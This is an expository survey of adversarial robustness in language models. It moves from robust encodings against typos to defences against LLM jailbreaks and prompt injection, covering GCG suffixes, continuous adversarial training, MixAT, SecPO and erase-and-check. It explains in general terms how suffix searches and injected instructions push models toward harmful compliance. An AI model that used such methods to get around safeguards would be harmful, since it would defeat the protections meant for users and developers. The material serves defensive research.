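Jones and colleagues shrink the perturbation set before it reaches the model, so they don't have to propagate bounds through the model. Their method, robust encodings, puts a fixed function $\alpha$ in front of the classifier $g$, so that the output for a text $x$ is $g(\alpha(x))$. If $\alpha$ maps a sentence and all its typo-ridden versions to the same encoding, no typo can change the output, whatever $g$ is. The classifier can therefore be BERT with ordinary training.

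A good encoding function needs both stability and fidelity, which trade off against each other. Stability means that the perturbed versions of a sentence map to few different encodings. Fidelity means that different sentences keep different encodings, so the classifier can still distinguish them. For example, a function that gives every sentence the same encoding is perfectly stable but useless for classification, while one that leaves every sentence unchanged has perfect fidelity but no stability.

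The attacker may make one typo in every word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter, or by swapping two adjacent letters, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. Jones and colleagues group the 100,000 most frequent words into clusters and replace each word with the most common word in its cluster.

Perfect stability requires any two words that share a possible typo to be in the same cluster. "At" and "aunt" can both become "aut", "at" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" and "about" can both become "abot". All four words must therefore share a cluster, even though "at" and "about" have no typo in common. One compromise is to put "at" and "about" in separate clusters, although typos of the rare word "abet" may then end up in more than one cluster. A typo that could have come from several words goes to the cluster of the most frequent one.

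To find such compromises automatically, Jones and colleagues give each clustering a score. It loses points for stability according to how many clusters the typos of each word can reach, weighted by how common the word is. It loses points for fidelity when words share a cluster. For two words with frequencies $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, their fidelity formula works out to a loss of

$$\frac{2\rho_1\rho_2}{\rho_1+\rho_2}.$$

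If one word is very rare, this is about twice its frequency, however common the other word is. Merging "abet" into the cluster of "at" therefore carries almost no penalty, while merging "at" with "about" carries a large one. The algorithm starts with each word in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merger that most improves the score, stopping when no merger improves it.

This also makes robust accuracy exactly computable. In 66% of SST-2 sentences, all the permitted typos lead to a single encoding, and most others have only a few, so one can run the classifier on every encoding. (For fewer than one example in 10,000 there were too many to try, and Jones and colleagues counted those as failures.)

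They compared the method with a typo corrector by Danish Pruthi and colleagues, a neural network trained on random typos that tries to restore the original words before the text goes to BERT. The table gives averages over six language tasks. They used only a quick, limited search to attack the defences without encodings, so the true robust accuracy of those defences is probably even lower than the table shows.

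| Defence in front of BERT | Unaltered | Under attack | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
| Data augmentation | 83.1% | 12.2% | unknown |
| Typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| Encodings, perfect stability | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Encodings, compromise | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

A typo corrector tries to recover the exact word, which would be better than mapping it to a cluster if it always worked. But the corrector is itself a network that an attacker can fool, and when it guesses wrong, BERT receives the wrong word. The encodings only need to map all of a word's typos to the same cluster, without recovering the word itself. They lower accuracy on unaltered text by 10 points, and the attacker then lowers it by only about 5 more.

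On SST-2, the compromise reaches 80.7% robust accuracy against typos in every word. Huang and colleagues' certified network reached 73.1% on similar sentences against three typos of a much more limited kind.

Scrambling the letters inside each word while leaving the first and last in place reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy to 15.7%. With encodings designed for this attack, robust accuracy was 81.4%, higher than for ordinary typos. Scrambling can confuse two words only if they share the same first letter, last letter and set of letters in between, as "trail" and "trial" do, so the encoding has to merge very few words.

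### Why synonyms resist merging

Jones and colleagues remark that their framework extends easily to synonyms. The definitions do, but Jia and colleagues had already tried the most stable version, which treats words linked by any chain of substitutes as the same word. With their lists, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into a single class that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", which a classifier of film reviews needs to tell apart. Of the remaining words, 79% had no substitutes.

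Chains of typos run out sooner than chains of synonyms, because most long words are a typo away from few other words, while synonyms keep leading to more synonyms. One can imagine getting from "good" to "bad" through "fine", "fair" and "poor", with each step looking harmless.

Cutting the chain restores fidelity, but the words on either side of the cut are still substitutes for each other, so the attacker can choose between two clusters wherever one of these words occurs. A review with 30 such words has $2^{30}$ possible encodings, about a billion, and the classifier has to be right on all of them.

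## What changes when the input can be almost any text?

Large language models answer requests by generating text one token at a time, and developers train them to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway. One much-studied kind takes a request the model would refuse and appends a string of tokens, which often looks like gibberish. If the attacker may append any string $s$ of up to $m$ tokens, the perturbation set of a request $x$ is

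$$U(x)=\{x\oplus s : |s|\le m\},$$

where $\oplus$ joins two texts and $|s|$ is the length of $s$. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and $m=20$, this set has about $10^{102}$ members. It is still a known set, because one line defines it and a short program can check whether a text belongs to it. It isn't even large by the standards of images. Its natural logarithm is about 235, compared with 8,700 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

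Nobody can precisely define the set of all paraphrases of a request, or of all persuasive ways to frame it, because membership depends on how readers interpret the text. The trainer has only samples. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that adversarially trained models still comply with requests they would otherwise refuse when someone puts them in the past tense or translates them. Such a failure may only mean that nobody thought to include past-tense requests in training, so the question of why robustness to known perturbations is hard doesn't directly apply to it.

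The definition of a correct answer also changes. A suffix can turn a request into a different one, so researchers can't require the model to give the same answer to every member of the set. They usually require only that the output be harmless. Attackers need a quantity to maximise, so they pick a compliant answer, for example one that opens with "Sure, here is", and search for the suffix that makes it most probable. Even if no suffix makes that answer probable, the model may still give other harmful answers. A model that refuses every request also meets the harmlessness requirement, so training has to reward useful answers to ordinary requests as well.

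### Searching embeddings instead of tokens

The standard search for suffixes is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Like HotFlip, it uses gradients to shortlist token replacements and then tests them. In 2024, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used such suffixes in a training method called R2D2. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the network for each adversarial example.

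Their own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), needs 20 passes. It leaves the tokens alone and perturbs their embeddings, the vectors by which the network represents them. Each vector may move a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$, so the search can follow the gradient in small steps, as it does for images. If $E(x)$ stands for the embeddings of a harmful request and $\delta$ for the perturbation that the search finds, training minimises

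$$-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid E(x)+\delta)\;+\;\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid E(x)+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y'\mid x').$$

The first two terms make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The last term rewards a good answer $y'$ to an ordinary request $x'$. Training took 299 times less computation than R2D2 and made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters considerably more robust on average to attacks that use real text. Fine-tuning one of the models without the perturbations gave no such gain.

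This success is odd because the ball of permitted embeddings contains hardly any real text. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distances between tokens in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Even the closest pair lay 30 times further apart than the perturbation radius of 0.001 used there, so a proof for that ball doesn't cover replacing a single word. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) mapped perturbed embeddings back to the nearest tokens and recovered the original text. CAT's balls are larger, with a radius of 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding, but they probably contain few other tokens, and they never contain a longer text. The blends of synonyms in earlier work included every substitution the attacker could make, but CAT trains the model against a different set of perturbations from the one the attacker uses.

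Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a one-layer transformer that solves regression problems. They prove an upper bound on its error when an attacker shifts its inputs, and for a given embedding matrix the bound falls as the radius $\epsilon$ used in training grows. This result makes it plausible that robustness carries over from embeddings to inputs. But the theorem's inputs are continuous vectors, so it applies to discrete tokens only by analogy.

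Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The significance level they report is consistent with a sample of only four versions of one model.

### What the gap costs

*MixAT* (2025) tested several kinds of adversarial training on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's answers. The last column counts a request if any attack in the comparison succeeded, including some not shown here.

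| Trained on | GCG suffixes | Paraphrases | PAIR | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0% | 65% | 7.5% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 77.5% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 70% |
| Internal activations | 45% | 62.5% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Embeddings around paraphrases (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
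| The same, plus GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 5% | 7.5% |

Training on suffixes protected the model against suffixes but not paraphrases, and training on paraphrases did the reverse. CAT stopped most suffixes, although its training included none, but was much less effective against paraphrases. MixAT paraphrases the request and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings, so its perturbations cover a part of the embedding space that CAT never reaches. Adding GCG suffixes further lowered the figures in the last column but took eight times as much computation.

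The row for internal activations gives results for a method that perturbs the outputs of the network's middle layers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) credits the method to Sheshadri, Casper and their colleagues. A second version lowered the figure in the last column to 52.5%, but the resulting model scored 22.9% on a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question, slightly worse than guessing.

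Single entries in the table deserve some caution. For PAIR on Zephyr-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues earlier reported success rates of 40% against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, the reverse of the order in the table. They used 40 requests, so each one changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points, but a reversal this large probably comes from differences in how the two teams ran the attack, not from the small sample.

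Training for robustness can also make a model much less useful. Fu and Wang applied CAT to six models and compared their answers to ordinary requests with those of an older reference model. Mistral-7B won 91% of these comparisons before training and 16% afterwards, while GCG's success rate against it fell from 74.6% to 7.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell only from 91% to 77%. Fu and Wang's theory suggests that very large and very small singular values of the embedding matrix (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions) both hurt robustness. Penalising their spread raised Mistral's win rate to 29% with about the same robustness to GCG, but it lowered a Llama model's win rate from 46% to 30%.

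Some apparent robustness comes from a shortcut, as it did with label leaking in images. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the harmful requests used in training were mostly commands. The R2D2 model had partly learned to refuse commands, so it refused "Tell me a story" but answered a harmful request that began with "Could you please".

Hu and colleagues trace failures like those on past-tense requests to the choice of training requests. CAT looks for the worst perturbation near each request, but a few hundred requests leave most of the language uncovered. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt for a given answer, and generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful answer. They kept the 16 most effective and ran CAT around those. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods. They also prove that the robust loss on generated prompts differs from the robust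 loss on real ones by at most $2M\tau$, where $M$ bounds the loss and $\tau$ measures how far the generator's prompts are from the real distribution. Nobody can measure $\tau$ for open-ended language, and an attacker can choose a prompt that is rare under both distributions.

### Training on real injected text

In prompt injection, a related attack, the attacker hides instructions in documents, e-mails or websites that a model reads for a user. The right answer is well defined again, because the model should respond as if the injected text weren't there.

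Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, build their training on this. Let $\pi_0$ be the undefended model, and let $x_{\text{inj}}$ be the input $x_{\text{clean}}$ with an injection added. An ideal model $\pi^*$ would satisfy

$$\pi^*(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}})=\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Nobody has such a model, but the trainer added the injections and can get the right-hand side by leaving them out. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence, instead kept the trained model close to $\pi_0(\cdot\mid x_{\text{inj}})$, and therefore close to the behaviour the defence was meant to remove. Meta-SecAlign reported attack success rates below 10% for fixed attacks, but newer adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 95% of the time.

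Chen and colleagues also went back to searching over real text during training, using PAIR and the best of 240 attempts for each example. They tested a 27-billion-parameter model on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. Their strongest adaptive attack, with 800 attempts per task, succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The model showed no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks of ordinary usefulness. Their main tests exclude attackers who can compute gradients, and outsiders have had little time to attack the model, which dates from October 2026. Caution is reasonable because *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

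### From short suffixes to long ones

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take longer to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on suffixes of a length proportional to $\sqrt M$ is enough to withstand suffixes of length $M$. Doubling the training length would then protect against suffixes four times as long.

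They proved this for a much simpler learner. A prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a regression problem, each an input with $d$ coordinates and its value under an unknown linear rule. A one-layer transformer with a linear form of attention then has to predict the value of a new input. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and may shift each of their inputs by a limited distance. If the model trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples and faces $M_{\text{test}}$ in use, its error is at most of the order

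$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}.$$

The last term stays the same if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$. The exponents arise because adversarial training shrinks the weight the model gives the examples roughly in proportion to $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$. The squared damage from an attack is proportional to $M_{\text{test}}^2$ times the square of that weight, which gives the ratio above.

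The theorem limits the damage an attacker can do, but it doesn't show that the model remains useful. In this setting, a model that ignores the examples and always predicts zero has an average error of $\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ whatever the suffix, where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ is the total variance of the input coordinates. The full bound contains the term $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, so it is always more than four times this error.

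The experiments are better evidence for real language models. Fu and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. On all five models, GCG's success rate correlated above 0.7 with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about $10^{613}$ suffixes of 120 tokens, so robustness can extend well beyond the set used in training. For Vicuna-7B, training took 13.8 hours with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50.

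These correlations support the claim that training on short suffixes helps against long ones. They are weaker evidence for the square root, since success rates would probably also correlate with other ratios that rise with the test length and fall with the training length. For two other suffix attacks, the correlation was significant on only some of the models. Longer training suffixes did little against PAIR, which doesn't use suffixes. Its success rate against Vicuna-7B was 84% without adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token suffixes.

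### Larger models and longer reasoning

In 2024, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues studied how model size affects robustness, using text classifiers built from language models with roughly ten million to 12 billion parameters. Without adversarial training, larger models were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not reliably so, and all remained easy to attack. For the same computation, adversarial training improved robustness far more than increasing model size did. Larger models generalised better from the attacks used in training to modified ones. When attackers also used more computation, defenders matched them in some settings and fell behind in others.

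*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) derives a more optimistic rule for a one-layer transformer, in which the largest perturbation the model can tolerate grows with the square root of the size of its attention heads. In synthetic experiments, the fitted exponent was 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5. But the perturbations are shifts in the distribution of tasks, not chosen suffixes, and the evidence from 21 real models is only qualitative.

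A model can also use more computation on each answer. In January 2025, researchers at OpenAI tested o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason at length before they reply. More reasoning lowered the success rate of many kinds of attack, often towards zero, even though the researchers had done no adversarial training for these tasks. It helped less where the rules about what the model may say were ambiguous, and some attacks worked by getting the model to reason less.

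### Guarantees for added tokens

In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a procedure that can prove something about all $10^{102}$ suffixes with only 21 checks. It filters the language model's input with a classifier that labels prompts as harmful or harmless.

1. Run the filter on the prompt as it arrives.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then erase the last two, and so on up to 20.
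3. Reject the prompt if the filter calls any of these versions harmful.

If an attacker has appended at most 20 tokens, one of the 21 versions is the original request. A filter that recognises the original request therefore catches it with any suffix up to that length. Certified accuracy on harmful requests is thus at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on them. Establishing this doesn't require searching for the worst suffix or looking inside the network.

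The number of checks rises steeply when the attacker can put tokens elsewhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens that may contain one inserted block of up to 20, the procedure has to try erasing every such block, which takes 1,811 checks. If up to 20 tokens can be scattered anywhere, it takes about $7\times10^{20}$ checks. Even with a limit of three scattered tokens, it takes 166,751.

Harmless prompts are also wrongly rejected, because a single false alarm is enough to reject a prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts, independently, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. Real errors are not independent, but cutting a text short can create them. For example, a few erasures can turn "How do I kill a frozen program?" into "How do I kill".

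Random deletion avoids trying every combination, but it is impractical against 20 insertions. Even when the vote is unanimous, RS-Del's bound guarantees the result against 20 inserted tokens only if the filter deletes about 97% of the text, which leaves about three tokens of a 100-token prompt.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes SmoothLLM, a randomised defence that applies voting to the language model itself. SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and goes by the majority of the responses. Even two copies, which require only one extra query, give some protection. But its guarantee assumes that a harmful suffix stops working once enough of its characters change. This tends to be true of GCG suffixes, but $U(x)$ also contains suffixes in ordinary language, which can still work after a few typos.
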